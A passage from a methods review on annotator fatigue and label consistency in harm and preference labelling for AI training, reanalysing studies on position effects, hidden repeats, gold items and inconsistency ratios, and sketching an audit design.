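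These declines look too large to be due to chance. Dividing each slope by its printed standard error gives t values of about 3.8 for hateful and 5.6 for offensive, and researchers usually treat anything above 2 as significant. However, all 15 people who labelled a batch saw its tweets in the same order, so comparing the first and last positions means comparing two different sets of 60 tweets. If the early tweets happened to be slightly nastier, the line would slope downwards even if no annotator's behaviour changed.

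The printed standard errors don't seem to allow for this. If every label were independent, the formula would be:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / (number of labels × variance of position) )

Here p is the share of tweets with the label. There were 44,550 labels, and positions from 1 to 50 have a variance of 208.25. With p at 30% for hateful and 56% for offensive, the formula gives 0.00015 and 0.00016, which match the figures in the paper. Beck and colleagues also ran versions that controlled for annotator, layout or batch, and the slopes barely changed, but none of those controls accounts for differences between the tweets within a batch.

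The design effect gives a rough correction. With 15 labels per tweet and a correlation of 0.4 between labels on the same tweet, the design effect is 1 + 14 × 0.4 = 6.6. The corrected standard errors are larger by a factor of √6.6, or about 2.6.

| Correlation between labels on one tweet | Design effect | t value, hateful | t value, offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (matches the printed errors) | 1.0 | 3.8 | 5.6 |
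| 0.3 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 0.4 | 6.6 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 |

This recalculation uses the printed figures and doesn't appear in the paper. The correlation is an assumption, although the agreement Kern and colleagues reported between layouts for the same tweets suggests very roughly 0.4 for hateful and 0.5 for offensive. The labels are public, so researchers could settle the question by repeating the analysis with labels grouped by tweet.

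The correction does not change the estimated declines but makes them much less certain. At a correlation of 0.4, hateful labels could have fallen by as much as 6.5 points over the batch or risen by about 1. Offensive labels plausibly fell by between 0.5 and 8 points. Beck and colleagues warn that failed randomisation might have caused the slopes, and that they cannot separate learning from fatigue because the order was fixed.

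Every layout showed the same tweets in the same positions, so chance differences between the tweets can't easily explain why the slopes differ between layouts. For offensive labels, the estimated fall over the batch was 6.8 points when each tweet had two screens with the offensive language question first, but only 0.8 points when annotators labelled all the tweets for hate speech and then again for offensive language. Fatigue doesn't explain this pattern either, since people in the two-pass layout had already made 50 judgements before they reached the offensive language question. Beck and colleagues found no clear pattern across the layouts. They suggest that fatigue or boredom may be responsible because the total workload was similar in all five.

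The two-pass layouts also allow a comparison that avoids the problem of fixed order, because different people answered the same question about the same tweets either before or after 50 other judgements. Those who answered it second gave fewer harm labels, by 4.6 points for offensive language and 1.7 points for hate speech. Both differences are in the direction expected from fatigue, and the one for offensive language is too large to be chance, even allowing for clustering by annotator.

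Fatigue isn't the only possible cause, because the order of the questions changed too. When both questions followed each tweet, their order made almost no difference to offensive labels, so order alone probably doesn't explain the gap. But someone who has just searched 50 tweets for hate speech may be more convinced that "offensive" means something different from "hateful". The evidence for fatigue is also mixed for hate speech, because the fitted lines start at about 35% of tweets labeled hateful in the second pass, compared with 34% in the first.

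The experiment had no answer key, so neither comparison shows whether the later labels were less accurate. Beck and colleagues also can't tell whether the decline would continue, level off or reverse after the fiftieth tweet.

### Does agreement fall over weeks?

Agreement between annotators fell much further in a longer project. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) describes how three students labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language that all three spoke natively. They practised on 65 tweets, then labelled the rest in seven batches of 500, marking each tweet as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate.

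Free-marginal kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. With five possible labels, this means two annotators agreed on about 94% of tweets at first and 68% at the end. The largest drop came between the fourth batch (0.82) and the fifth (0.64). The decline doesn't show in the overall kappa of 0.76, which counts as excellent by a common rule of thumb. Abdulmumin and colleagues mention an earlier project on three Nigerian languages that also reported falling agreement across batches but did not investigate why.

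Speed doesn't explain the drop in agreement. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, but most of that speedup came between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable. Agreement fell most sharply after speed had levelled off. Annotators also spent about as long on tweets they agreed on as on tweets they disagreed on. The early speedup looks like learning, so a developer who used speed alone to detect carelessness would have suspected the wrong batches.

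Abdulmumin and colleagues see signs that annotators were labelling without much thought. The average length of a run of identical labels grew from 1.4 or 1.5 in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. The trend was clear for two of the three annotators. From the fifth batch onwards, those two also gave the same label five or more times in a row more often.

However, runs also depend on how common each label is. If labels come in random order, the expected average run is:

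average run length = 1 / (1 − sum of squared label shares)

The final dataset is about 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral. With those shares, even careful annotators labelling tweets in random order would produce runs of the same label averaging 1.62 tweets. If the shares were 10%, 30% and 60%, the average would be 1.85. So the longer runs could come from batches with more neutral tweets, or from annotators who had begun to favour "neutral" while still reading every tweet. Shuffling each annotator's labels within a batch and measuring the runs again would show how much of the growth in run length is not explained by changes in the label shares.

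The kinds of disagreement are also hard to interpret. Most disagreements were between negative and neutral (1,448 cases, counting each pair of annotators separately). Abdulmumin and colleagues say in one place that confusion between these two labels grew in the later batches, which would fit a change in how annotators separated them. Elsewhere, they say that this confusion was stable and that disagreement rose across all pairs of labels, which would fit carelessness better. Tweet length made little difference to agreement (kappa was about 0.77 for the shortest tweets and 0.73 for the longest), so longer tweets are unlikely to explain the rise in disagreement.

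### Why did people agree when they labelled at the same time?

The strongest predictor of agreement was the time between the first and last annotator's label on the same tweet.

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label a tweet at about the same time have similar energy levels and interpret borderline cases similarly. When they label it further apart, other work in between may change each person's standard. If so, asking annotators to finish each batch within a short window would improve agreement at no extra cost.

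The timings suggest another explanation. The annotators probably kept pace with each other deliberately for part of the work. Three people who work separately seldom stay within a minute of each other for long. If one takes 10 seconds per tweet and another takes 12, they are a minute apart after 30 tweets. Independent annotators who started a batch together should therefore have produced many gaps between a minute and an hour long, but there were only 120 of those, compared with 901 under a minute.

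The annotators may have sat side by side and discussed the tweets, or copied one another's answers. Abdulmumin and colleagues state that the annotators worked independently and had no access to each other's labels, but labelling software can't stop people in the same room from talking. A kappa of 0.98 is also surprisingly high for a task where the researchers themselves consider the line between negative and neutral ambiguous. A gradual change in standards or energy would not obviously make agreement drop so much after one minute and then no further between an hour and a day.

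If the annotators did confer, the early batches would overstate how well they agreed when they worked alone. Part of the fall in kappa would then come from annotators going back to labelling independently, and the lower figures would be more accurate. The recommendation for short windows would also be risky, because short windows might increase agreement by encouraging people to confer.

Even if the annotators didn't confer, the study can't show that long gaps caused disagreement, because it didn't randomly assign tweets to short or long gaps. The average gap was less than a day in the first two batches and more than 20 days in the last, so anything else that changed during the project could be responsible. For example, the students may have been tired from studying rather than from labelling. The fifth batch overlapped with the end of a university quarter, when students have many tests and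 deadlines, and two annotators finished the last batch just before a pause in non-academic activities. A fairer test would randomly assign some tweets to be labelled within the same hour and others on different days, with the annotators in separate rooms.

### A jump between two days

Labels can also change between sessions while staying steady within each one. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of antithesis in research papers, had two annotators label items in random order, with "annoying" as one of the labels. One annotator's rate of "annoying" labels was flat after the first fifth of the work. The other annotator labelled two batches on different days. Among papers from 2026, this annotator's rate was flat within each batch but rose from 5.6% in the first to 10.0% in the second.

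A change of mood or standard fits the near doubling better than fatigue does, because the increase appeared overnight and didn't grow during the day. The researchers had also analysed the first batch before anyone labelled the second, which might have primed the annotators. They checked for this by comparing results across batches and found no significant change in the difference they were studying. Two annotators are too few to show how common such jumps are, but researchers who looked only at position within a batch would have missed this one.

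Hidden repeats (items shown again without warning) gave little sign of steady drift in either direction. One annotator kept the same label on 61 of 80 repeats and the other on 67 of 80. The first changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, while the second changed two to "annoying" and none away. These changes were too few to detect a modest shift.

Because the items came in random order, the jump affects all groups of papers about equally. But if annotators judged one chatbot on Monday and another on Tuesday, a similar jump could look like a difference between the chatbots.

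### Long-term workers who stayed steady

The largest study of long-term annotation work, *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016), found little decline. It analysed about nine million annotations from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Workers described parts of images, wrote questions and answers about images, or checked whether other people's questions and answers were correct. The checking task, which is the closest to labelling AI outputs, contained 50 question-and-answer pairs and took about three minutes.

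Hata and colleagues expected fatigue to lower quality, so they compared each worker's accuracy at the beginning and end of their time on a task. They included only workers who had completed at least 100 tasks.

| Task | Workers | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

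The median worker in the checking group did 181 tasks, or about 9,000 judgements, and accuracy rose slightly. A worker's average accuracy over the first five tasks predicted their accuracy in the last tenth of their work to within 3.4 points on average.

In a further experiment with 1,134 workers, Hata and colleagues varied how accurate work had to be for them to accept it. Workers kept to their usual quality whatever the target, and many of those who fell short of a difficult one left. If workers were satisficing, or doing only enough to have their work accepted, those with an easy target should have done worse.

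These results are evidence against the idea that repetitive work inevitably lowers quality, but they don't rule out fatigue. Workers could stop whenever they liked, so those who became tired or bored may have left before their hundredth task. The start and end points also refer to a person's whole time on a task, often spread over weeks, so the averages might look flat even if someone got worse in the fourth hour of every session and recovered overnight. The study is therefore better evidence about months of voluntary work than about one long shift.

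The accuracy measure for the checking task is also weak. Hata and colleagues counted a vote as correct if it matched the majority of three votes, including the worker's own. The majority approved roughly 88% of the questions and answers, so a worker who clicked "correct" every time would have scored about as well as the real workers did. They checked 1,000 of the majority verdicts by hand and collected new votes on 15,000 others, which showed that the verdicts were reliable but not that each worker was paying attention.

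Workers who described images did become slightly more repetitive, as the share of unique two-word phrases fell from 82.4% to 78.4%. Hata and colleagues found that experienced workers settle into stable routines that make them faster. Annotators who write a justification for each preference might likewise start reusing stock phrases without their choices getting worse.

### Do larger batches have more disagreement?

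A study of another crowdsourcing marketplace found less disagreement in jobs with more items. Jain, Das Sarma and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Workers, Developing Effective Tasks, and Enhancing Marketplace Dynamics*, examined about 27 million small tasks from 2012 to 2016. They grouped identical tasks and split the groups by the number of items in the job. Median disagreement, the share of worker pairs who gave different answers about the same item, was 0.169 for jobs with fewer than 56 items and 0.086 for larger ones. Workers also finished each task faster in larger jobs.

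We can learn little from this result about how long one person can work well, because Jain and colleagues counted all the items in a job, which the marketplace might divide among hundreds of workers. In a job with 1,000 items, each person could label only ten. Larger jobs may also attract more serious workers, as Jain and colleagues suggest, and the companies that post them may write the instructions more carefully. Jain and colleagues left out tasks with disagreement above 0.5, mainly to exclude subjective questions with written answers. For simple rating tasks, which are the closest to harm and preference labels, the number of items made no significant difference.

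Gao and Parameswaran (2014), in *Finish Them!*, varied the amount of work in a single task. Workers on Mechanical Turk decided whether both photographs in a pair showed the same athlete. A task contained 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 pairs and always paid two cents. Average accuracy was 92.7%, 90.4%, 91.6%, 90.0% and 89.5% respectively, and the differences were not statistically significant.

The fall of about three points from the smallest tasks to the largest could still be real. Only 100 tasks of the largest size were completed, so the experiment might have been too small to detect a modest decline. Pay per pair also fell by four-fifths as tasks grew, so any decline might reflect lower pay rather than fatigue. In a later experiment, Gao and Parameswaran changed the task size from hour to hour. Accuracy over five days averaged 91.7% for tasks of 20 pairs and 91.1% for tasks of 50, and it was higher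 for the larger tasks on two of the five days. They capped tasks at 50 pairs to limit fatigue, so the experiment provides no evidence about larger tasks.

Very short tasks have their own drawback, because they leave workers little time to learn. Roitero (2020), in *Cheap IR Evaluation*, describes crowd workers who judged how relevant documents were to a search, eight documents at a time. Workers were slower on their first task than on average, which suggests that they learned with practice, although those who returned for more tasks may have been faster from the start.

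Roitero also measured how closely judgements matched those of experts when the analysis included only the first two to seven documents in each task. Judgements on a 0 to 100 scale matched the experts' better than those on an open-ended scale, and the advantage grew as more documents were included. This could mean that people learned to use the 0 to 100 scale better, or that the open-ended scale became harder to use consistently. The comparison doesn't show whether agreement with experts rose or fell later in a task, and a task of eight documents is too short to reveal the effects of a long session.

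### Preference labels in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers on preference labels tend to describe precautions against fatigue rather than measure its effects. In *SIPO* (2025), which trained image generators on human preferences, annotators judged 200 side-by-side comparisons and could take breaks when they wanted. The researchers shuffled the comparisons separately for each group of annotators, which implies that everyone in a group saw the same order. If so, an item's position could still affect its majority label, as it could with the tweets. Without a comparison of early and late labels, we can't tell whether fatigue was a problem or whether the breaks helped.

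*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) claims to have measured fatigue. It reports that quality declined less over long sessions with its new method of recording preferences than with a simple choice between two answers, and that the new method took 15.7% less time. However, only five annotators used each method, so the differences could easily come from the people rather than the method. This makes the study weak evidence about fatigue in preference labelling generally.

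*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* measured self-agreement after three days, but it can't show whether labels get worse over a long session because its final dataset contains only 821 judgements from 87 people, an average of fewer than ten each. The researchers had removed another 151 judgements, about 16% of the total, because of incomplete answers, failed attention checks or other unusual behaviour. So even in a short task, a substantial share of preference labels may be unusable for reasons that have little to do with fatigue. A developer who found the same share of poor labels at the end of a long session would need to know the share at the beginning before blaming the session's length.

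### Is there a safe maximum?

The evidence doesn't support any particular limit on the size of a batch or the length of a session. Beck and colleagues' annotators labelled up to 50 tweets, Hata and colleagues' checking tasks contained 50 judgements, and Gao and Parameswaran's largest tasks had 50 pairs of photographs. The researchers chose that number themselves, and none of them found that quality dropped after the fiftieth item. A developer could reasonably adopt a limit of 50 as a precaution, but should not present it as a research finding.

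The number of items is also a poor measure of work. Hata and colleagues' workers made 50 judgements in about three minutes. An annotator comparing 50 pairs of 300-word chatbot answers would have to read 30,000 words, which would take two hours at 250 words a minute, not counting time to think. A limit based on reading time would be easier to apply across different tasks, although these studies don't show what that limit should be.

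Limiting batch size may also fail to limit how long annotators work in one session. An annotator can finish a batch of 50 and immediately start another, so ten such batches in an afternoon could be as tiring as one batch of 500. Spreading the work over many days would avoid that, but it gives annotators more chances to return with a different standard, as one annotator apparently did when labelling papers as annoying.

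If each batch goes to a new person, making batches very short means that more labels come from people still learning the task. Suppose annotators need ten items to learn a task. With batches of 20, half of all labels come from this learning period, compared with a tenth for batches of 100. A developer who shortened batches to prevent fatigue could end up with more errors from inexperience. Giving newcomers practice items and discarding those labels would avoid the problem.

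A direct test would give annotators the same items in separate random orders, so that each item came early in the session for some and late for others, and compare the labels with known answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 87%, researchers would need about 1,800 independent labels from early in the session and 1,800 from late in it. They would need more if labels from the same person or on the same item tended to be similar. That is a small amount of work for a company that collects hundreds of thousands of preference labels, but more than the short studies of 2025 and 2026 could provide.

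## How can attention and fatigue be measured?

Nobody can observe attention directly, so developers infer it from the labels, the annotator's behaviour on the page, or what the annotator tells them. All of this evidence is ambiguous. A fast annotator may be careless or skilled, and one who disagrees with everyone else may be tired or hold a minority view.

### Gold items and attention checks

Gold items are the most direct test of accuracy. Developers usually record the share each annotator gets right, but a single score for a whole batch can't reveal fatigue. An annotator whose accuracy falls from 90% in the first half to 70% in the second scores 80% overall, the same as someone who stays at 80% throughout. To detect a decline, a developer has to score early and late gold items separately and rotate items between the early and late positions, so that the late ones aren't simply harder.

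Scores based on a few gold items are also unreliable for individual annotators. If a developer rejects anyone who scores below 80% on ten gold items, an annotator whose true accuracy is 90% has a 7% chance of failing, and one whose true accuracy is 70% has a 38% chance of passing. With 50 gold items, those chances fall to about 1% and 8%.

Easy gold items are a weak test of attention, because an annotator can skim and still spot an obvious slur. Harder ones often have no agreed answer. For preference labels, the "correct" choice may only reflect the developer's taste, and annotators whose pay depends on gold scores will learn to guess it. They may also recognise reused gold items.

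An attention check is an item that anyone who reads it should get right, such as a plainly hateful post or a text containing an instruction to choose a particular option. *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023) describes an experiment in which 28 speakers of German and English labelled the same 96 short texts as hateful or not in two rounds, with four attention checks in each round. Changing the language of half the texts between rounds did not make the labels less stable.

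Of the 28 people, 22 got all eight checks right, and the main results cover only them. Abercrombie and colleagues note that agreement was comparable when they included the other six. Those six may have been just as attentive as the rest. If everyone had a 97% chance of answering each check correctly, we would expect about 78% of people to pass all eight, and 22 of 28 is 79%. Passing also didn't guarantee consistency, since the share of labels that each of the 22 kept from one round to the next ranged from 20.0% to 91.6%.

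### Hidden repeats

Hidden repeats work even when nobody knows the right answer, so they also suit preferences and borderline harms.

The 22 annotators kept 74.5% of their hate speech labels on average. That doesn't mean a quarter of the labels were wrong, because a slip in either round is enough to produce a mismatch. If an annotator departs from their usual answer to a yes/no question with probability e, two labels on the same item differ with this probability:

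probability of a changed label = 2e(1 − e)

A 25.5% rate of change corresponds to an e of 15%. In practice, the slips are probably concentrated on borderline texts.

Like agreement between annotators, self-agreement can be high by chance when one label is much more common than the other. Kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.49 for the hate speech labels.

The lowest score, 20.0%, is hard to explain by inattention, because a person clicking at random would give the same label in both rounds about half the time. Someone who reversed four-fifths of their labels probably used a very different standard in each round, unless the data contain an error.

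Abercrombie and colleagues measured stability over two to eight weeks, and every participant finished each round in under 30 minutes. Long sessions therefore can't explain the changes, so the 74.5% is a useful baseline for how much people contradict themselves even in short tasks. The researchers chose a long gap because people may remember their answers when an item is repeated in the same session, as happens in most studies that use repeats. They saw no further decline in self-agreement after the second week, although they had few data points.

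Some of the disagreement between annotators was probably due to individuals labeling the same text differently on different occasions. Two annotators disagreed on 35.8% of texts, and an annotator disagreed with their own earlier label on 25.5%. Stable differences between people may therefore account for only about ten percentage points of the disagreement. The majority label was more stable than individual labels, staying the same for 88.4% of texts.

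*A small worked case*

The two annotators in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* marked uses of the phrase "rather than" as annoying, legitimate or unsure. Each labelled 80 items twice, 40 from early in each of two batches. One annotator gave the same label both times for 61 items (76%), and the other for 67 (84%). Few of the changes were outright reversals. The first annotator switched between "legitimate" and "unsure" in 11 of 19 changes, and the second in 11 of 13.

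The researchers checked separately for drift by position and by day. For the annotator who kept 67 labels, the odds of an "annoying" label were 2.5 times as high at the end of the work as at the start, though the evidence was weak (p = 0.07). As described earlier, the rate was flat within each batch and jumped between the two days, so the position result alone would misleadingly suggest a gradual change. The hidden repeats were poorly suited to detecting that jump because the researchers repeated items within a batch. Detecting such changes requires repeating some of one day's items on the next day.

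A small number of repeats can also make an annotator look more consistent than they are. The annotator who had kept 76% of labels later kept all ten labels in another set. Someone whose true rate was still 76% would do that about 6% of the time.

### Why else might a repeated label change?

People may change a label because they never had an opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many labels used to train AI systems don't record real preferences. They looked for cases in the PRISM dataset where one person had rated the same answer to the same message more than once. One annotator gave a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale.

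The researchers examined 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 25 to annotators having no real preference, 14 to preferences formed on the spot, and one to a real but unsettled view. They attributed only four to confusion or careless reading, such as a score of 91 for a reply that merely repeated the user's message. These explanations are the researchers' own judgements, based on the content. They selected only inconsistent cases, so the figures can't show how often annotators change their ratings. The matched ratings could also follow different earlier conversations, which might have justified some of the changes.

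Rewording an item makes it harder to remember but may also change its meaning. Ghafouri and colleagues compared harm ratings for two requests about disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems, which they considered equivalent. The two ratings differed by more than 30 points for 24% of annotators, and one person rated one version 100 and the other 0. However, annotators in general seem to have found one wording more dangerous, since the average ratings were 79.6 and 64.7. Part of the difference between each annotator's two ratings may therefore come from a shared reaction to the wording.

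For routine work, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 labels at 50 cents each adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. That is cheap, but their minimum of 15 to 20 repeats per person is too low for judging individuals. If an annotator's true rate of self-agreement is 75%, the rate observed over 20 repeats will usually fall between 55% and 95%. Each person must also label 400 items to reach 20 repeats at a 5% repeat rate. When people label only 50 items each, repeats can show how consistent the group is but can't identify its careless members.

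### Time per item and runs of identical labels

Labelling software can easily record how long an item stays on screen before the annotator labels it. Very short times can prove that someone didn't read everything. Two answers of 300 words each take about two and a half minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so an annotator who chooses after ten seconds can't have read both in full. The choice may still be correct, because if one answer opens with a pointless refusal, the annotator may not need to read further.

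Above that minimum, speed does not reliably indicate quality. Skilled annotators are fast because they know the instructions and what to look for. In the Setswana project, most of the speedup came well before agreement fell. Long times are ambiguous too, since the annotator may have been thinking hard or taking a break.

Comparing each annotator's speed with their own usual speed removes some of this ambiguity. A developer can estimate how long each person usually takes for an item of a given length, then look for late items that the person finished unusually quickly or slowly. The developer still needs gold items or repeated items to tell whether the labels got worse. Requiring a minimum time per item is of limited help, because an annotator can wait for a button to unlock without reading.

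Runs of identical labels may be a sign that an annotator keeps pressing the same key. But the expected length of a run depends on how common each label is, as in the Setswana project. If 2% of outputs are harmful and the order is random, a careful annotator's runs will average about 25 items, so a long string of "harmless" labels is normal in ordinary traffic.

Runs are more informative for preference labels when software shuffles the left and right sides. A careful annotator should then choose each side about half the time, with runs averaging two comparisons. Chance alone should still produce about one run of ten or more in 1,000 comparisons. Several such runs near the end of a session would be more concerning, especially if the annotator also started missing gold items.

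### Mouse logs, scroll logs and eye tracking

A web page can record cursor movements, clicks, scrolling and whether the annotator switched to another tab. These logs are most useful for showing that the annotator could not have read a passage. If the dangerous step in a long answer is below the edge of the screen and the annotator never scrolls down, their "harmless" label covers only the part they saw.

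Text being on screen doesn't prove that anyone read it. Logs also vary with equipment. An annotator with a large monitor may not need to scroll, and one who uses keyboard shortcuts may barely move the mouse. A rule that flags "too little movement" could flag people because they have large screens. Before using such a rule, a developer would need to test whether the people it flags do worse on gold items in the same task.

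Eye tracking gives more direct evidence of reading. A camera estimates where the annotator is looking, and software records how long their gaze rests on each part of the screen. This can help explain why an annotator missed a harm. If they never looked at the dangerous sentence, they failed to find it. If they looked at it for several seconds and still chose "harmless", the cause is more likely to be their understanding of it or their threshold for harm. Gold items can't distinguish these cases, because the label is wrong in both.

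Eye tracking can show where someone is looking, but a tired person can stare at a line without taking it in. Some systems also use blinking or changes in pupil size as signs of fatigue, but pupil size also changes with the brightness of the screen and the difficulty of the task. Ordinary webcams may be too imprecise to determine which line someone is reading, and precise equipment is easier to use in a small laboratory study than with hundreds of people working from home. Annotators who know that a camera is following their eyes may also read more carefully than usual.

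### Asking annotators how they feel

Annotators can report tiredness, boredom or low confidence that isn't apparent from their labels. A short question after each batch takes little time, and annotators' answers can also help identify causes that logs would not record, such as confusing instructions or distressing material.

However, people's impressions of their own work can be wrong. In the study of "rather than", the annotator who kept 61 labels felt that the phrase was becoming more annoying as the work went on, but their overall rate of "annoying" labels showed no net rise. The feeling may have been real but changed few labels. It may also have affected only some material, since all four of this annotator's "annoying" labels for papers from 2019 came in the second batch.

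Paid annotators also have a reason to hide fatigue if they think they will lose work by admitting it. Gooding and colleagues suspected a similar pressure when their annotators praised a tool built by their employer. Developers may get more honest answers if they collect them anonymously and promise not to use them to set pay.

Some researchers hope to use fatigue scores to decide who labels what. Mortágua's (2025) master's thesis, *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, tested a system that chose annotators by their past accuracy, mood and fatigue. The system reduced labelling errors, but the annotators were simulated and programmed to perform worse when tired. The result suggests that an accurate fatigue score could be useful, but provides no evidence that self-reports or any other measure can accurately score fatigue in real people.

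### Can consistency be measured without repeats?

Ghafouri and colleagues also propose an inconsistency ratio that needs no repeated items. They calculated it for PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 annotators rated from 0 to 100 how harmful various prompts were. Three language models sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and the researchers kept only the themes on which all three models agreed. For each annotator and each theme with at least five rated prompts, the ratio is:

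inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of the same size from all of that annotator's ratings

A ratio well below 1 means the annotator rated prompts on the same theme more alike than prompts chosen at random. A ratio near 1 means the theme made no difference to the spread. Dividing by each person's own variance adjusts for some people using more of the scale than others. Most annotators had an average ratio below 1, and there was no separate cluster of bad annotators.

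Ghafouri and colleagues compared annotators below and above the median ratio, and the more consistent half gave harm ratings that averaged 13.19 points higher. Removing the less consistent half would therefore raise the overall mean by about 6.6 points, though the abstract says that filtering out inconsistent annotators shifts it by over 13. The abstract also says that filtering flips the majority label for 18.6% of prompts.

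To get majority labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators changed the labels of 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. The paper doesn't explain its 18.6% figure, but it may be the sum of these changes, since 28 is about that share of 150 prompts. If so, leaving out the less consistent half changed only about 11% of labels.

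Some of those flips could be due to chance, since a prompt that splits people almost evenly can flip whenever the pool of annotators changes. Repeatedly removing a random half of the annotators, each time from the full pool, would show how many flips to expect without filtering for consistency.

### Is the ratio tied to the mean rating?

Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators with higher ratios tended to give lower mean harm ratings (r = −0.65). They conclude that inconsistent annotators are systematically more permissive. But the ratio could also make permissive annotators look inconsistent.

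The formula alone doesn't guarantee such a link, because adding ten points to every rating would leave both variances unchanged. The mix of prompts can produce one. In this invented example, a theme contains five severe and five moderate prompts, and the annotators also rate ten harmless prompts outside the theme.

| | Strict annotator | Permissive annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Rating for each severe prompt | 90 | 90 |
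| Rating for each moderate prompt | 90 | 10 |
| Rating for each harmless prompt | 10 | 10 |
| Mean rating | 50 | 30 |
| Inconsistency ratio | 0 | 1.4 |

Both annotators always follow a clear rule. The strict one counts moderate prompts as harmful, so all ten ratings in the theme are the same. The permissive one counts them as harmless, which splits the ratings within the theme and gives a worse ratio than random grouping would. If the theme contained moderate and harmless prompts instead, the bias would reverse and the strict annotator would look inconsistent.

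This example shows only that such a link is possible. To find out how much of the correlation it explains, researchers could simulate perfectly consistent annotators with different thresholds, have them rate the actual prompts and calculate their ratios.

The published variance estimates also suggest that the ratio is a poor basis for deciding which annotators to remove. In a model that included annotators' demographic and psychological traits, differences between themes accounted for about half of the remaining variation in the ratio, and differences between annotators for only about 11%. One possible explanation is that some themes contain a wider range of prompts.

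It also offers no evidence about reviewing many items together. The study didn't vary batch size, and a high ratio could occur as easily in an annotator's first ten minutes as in their fourth hour.

### Filtering out carelessness without filtering out a viewpoint

Removing the permissive annotator in the example would raise the harm rate without removing any mistakes. A simpler filter, such as dropping everyone who often disagrees with the majority, can have the same problem. The remaining labels will agree more, partly because the filter removed people with minority views.

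Repeating some items without telling reviewers helps distinguish careless reviewers from those with unusual but settled views, who should give most repeated items the same label both times. Repeats work best alongside measures of agreement with other reviewers and a few gold items whose labels are clear under any reasonable standard.

| Annotator | Labels on repeats | Agreement with others | Clear gold items |
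|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with a common view | Mostly the same | High | Mostly right |
| Careful, with a minority view | Mostly the same | Low on contested items | Mostly right |
| Careless or tired | Often different | Low | Often wrong |
| Marks everything harmless | Always the same | High if harm is rare | Wrong on every harmful item |

These patterns are only a guide. A careful annotator may change their mind about contested items, and one who misunderstands the question may still answer consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of an annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant something else. That annotator could give the same answer every time an item is repeated, and the developer might discover the problem only by asking how they understood the question.

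Repeats can also identify difficult items. Abercrombie and colleagues treat an item as subjective when people keep their own labels but disagree with each other, and as ambiguous or difficult when people also contradict themselves. Across their texts, agreement between people and people's agreement with themselves had a correlation of 0.62, so items that divided people also tended to produce unstable labels. A developer who filters annotators without accounting for item difficulty could penalise those who received the hardest items.

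If a person becomes careless only late in a session, the developer can discard or re-collect those labels and keep the earlier ones. Comparing the harm rate before and after filtering would show whether filtering has also changed the standard for harm. Ghafouri and colleagues say they don't know whether filtering or reweighting by consistency improves a reward model.

### An audit that a project could run

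None of these measures can show by itself that long batches or large sets cause worse labels. To show that, a project needs to assign batch length and set size at random. It could give some annotators batches of 25 screens and others batches of 100, and independently assign two or four answers to a screen. Larger sets would then not also mean shorter batches, as they usually do. Screens with four answers still take longer to read, so the project should record the number of words as well as the number of screens.

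Every condition should use the same prompts, with a separate random order for each annotator. For preference labels, the analysis should compare judgments of the same pair of answers when the pair appears alone and when it appears with two other answers. For harm labels, it should compare judgments of the same answer in both set sizes. Pay should depend on time, because a fixed payment per batch would give people in long batches less for each item.

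In the long batches, the project should place some hidden repeats with both copies early, some with both copies late, and some with one copy early and the other late. At least 20 items should separate the copies. The table uses invented error rates to show why the placement matters. Each figure is the share of repeats on which a yes/no label would change.

| What happens during the batch | Both early | One early, one late | Both late |
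|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators slip on 15% of items throughout | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| Slips rise from 10% to 20% | 18% | 26% | 32% |
| Slips stay at 10%, but the standard changes on 10% of items | 18% | 24% | 18% |

Early-late repeats alone would give almost the same figure in all three cases. With all three placements, researchers could distinguish growing carelessness from a changed standard. Repeating a few items on another day would also show overnight jumps.

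The main analysis of harm labels could use this model:

log-odds of "harmful" = b0 + b1 × position + b2 × condition + b3 × (position × condition) + annotator effect + item effect

The annotator effect accounts for some people being generally stricter or more permissive than others, and the item effect for some outputs being more harmful than others. The coefficient b1 measures how labels change with position, b2 how they differ between conditions, and b3 whether they change faster in one condition than in another. With four combinations of batch length and set size, each factor would have its own terms. The project should also let the effect of position vary between annotators, because if half of them became stricter and half more permissive, b1 could be close to zero even though their labels had changed.

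Preference labels need a different outcome variable, because a tired annotator has no particular reason to favour answer A over answer B when their sides are random. The model can instead use a pair's position in each annotator's sequence to predict whether two annotators disagree about it.

The number of items needed depends on the smallest change worth detecting. For a rise in disagreement between two conditions, the usual formula is:

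items per condition = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p2 − p1)²

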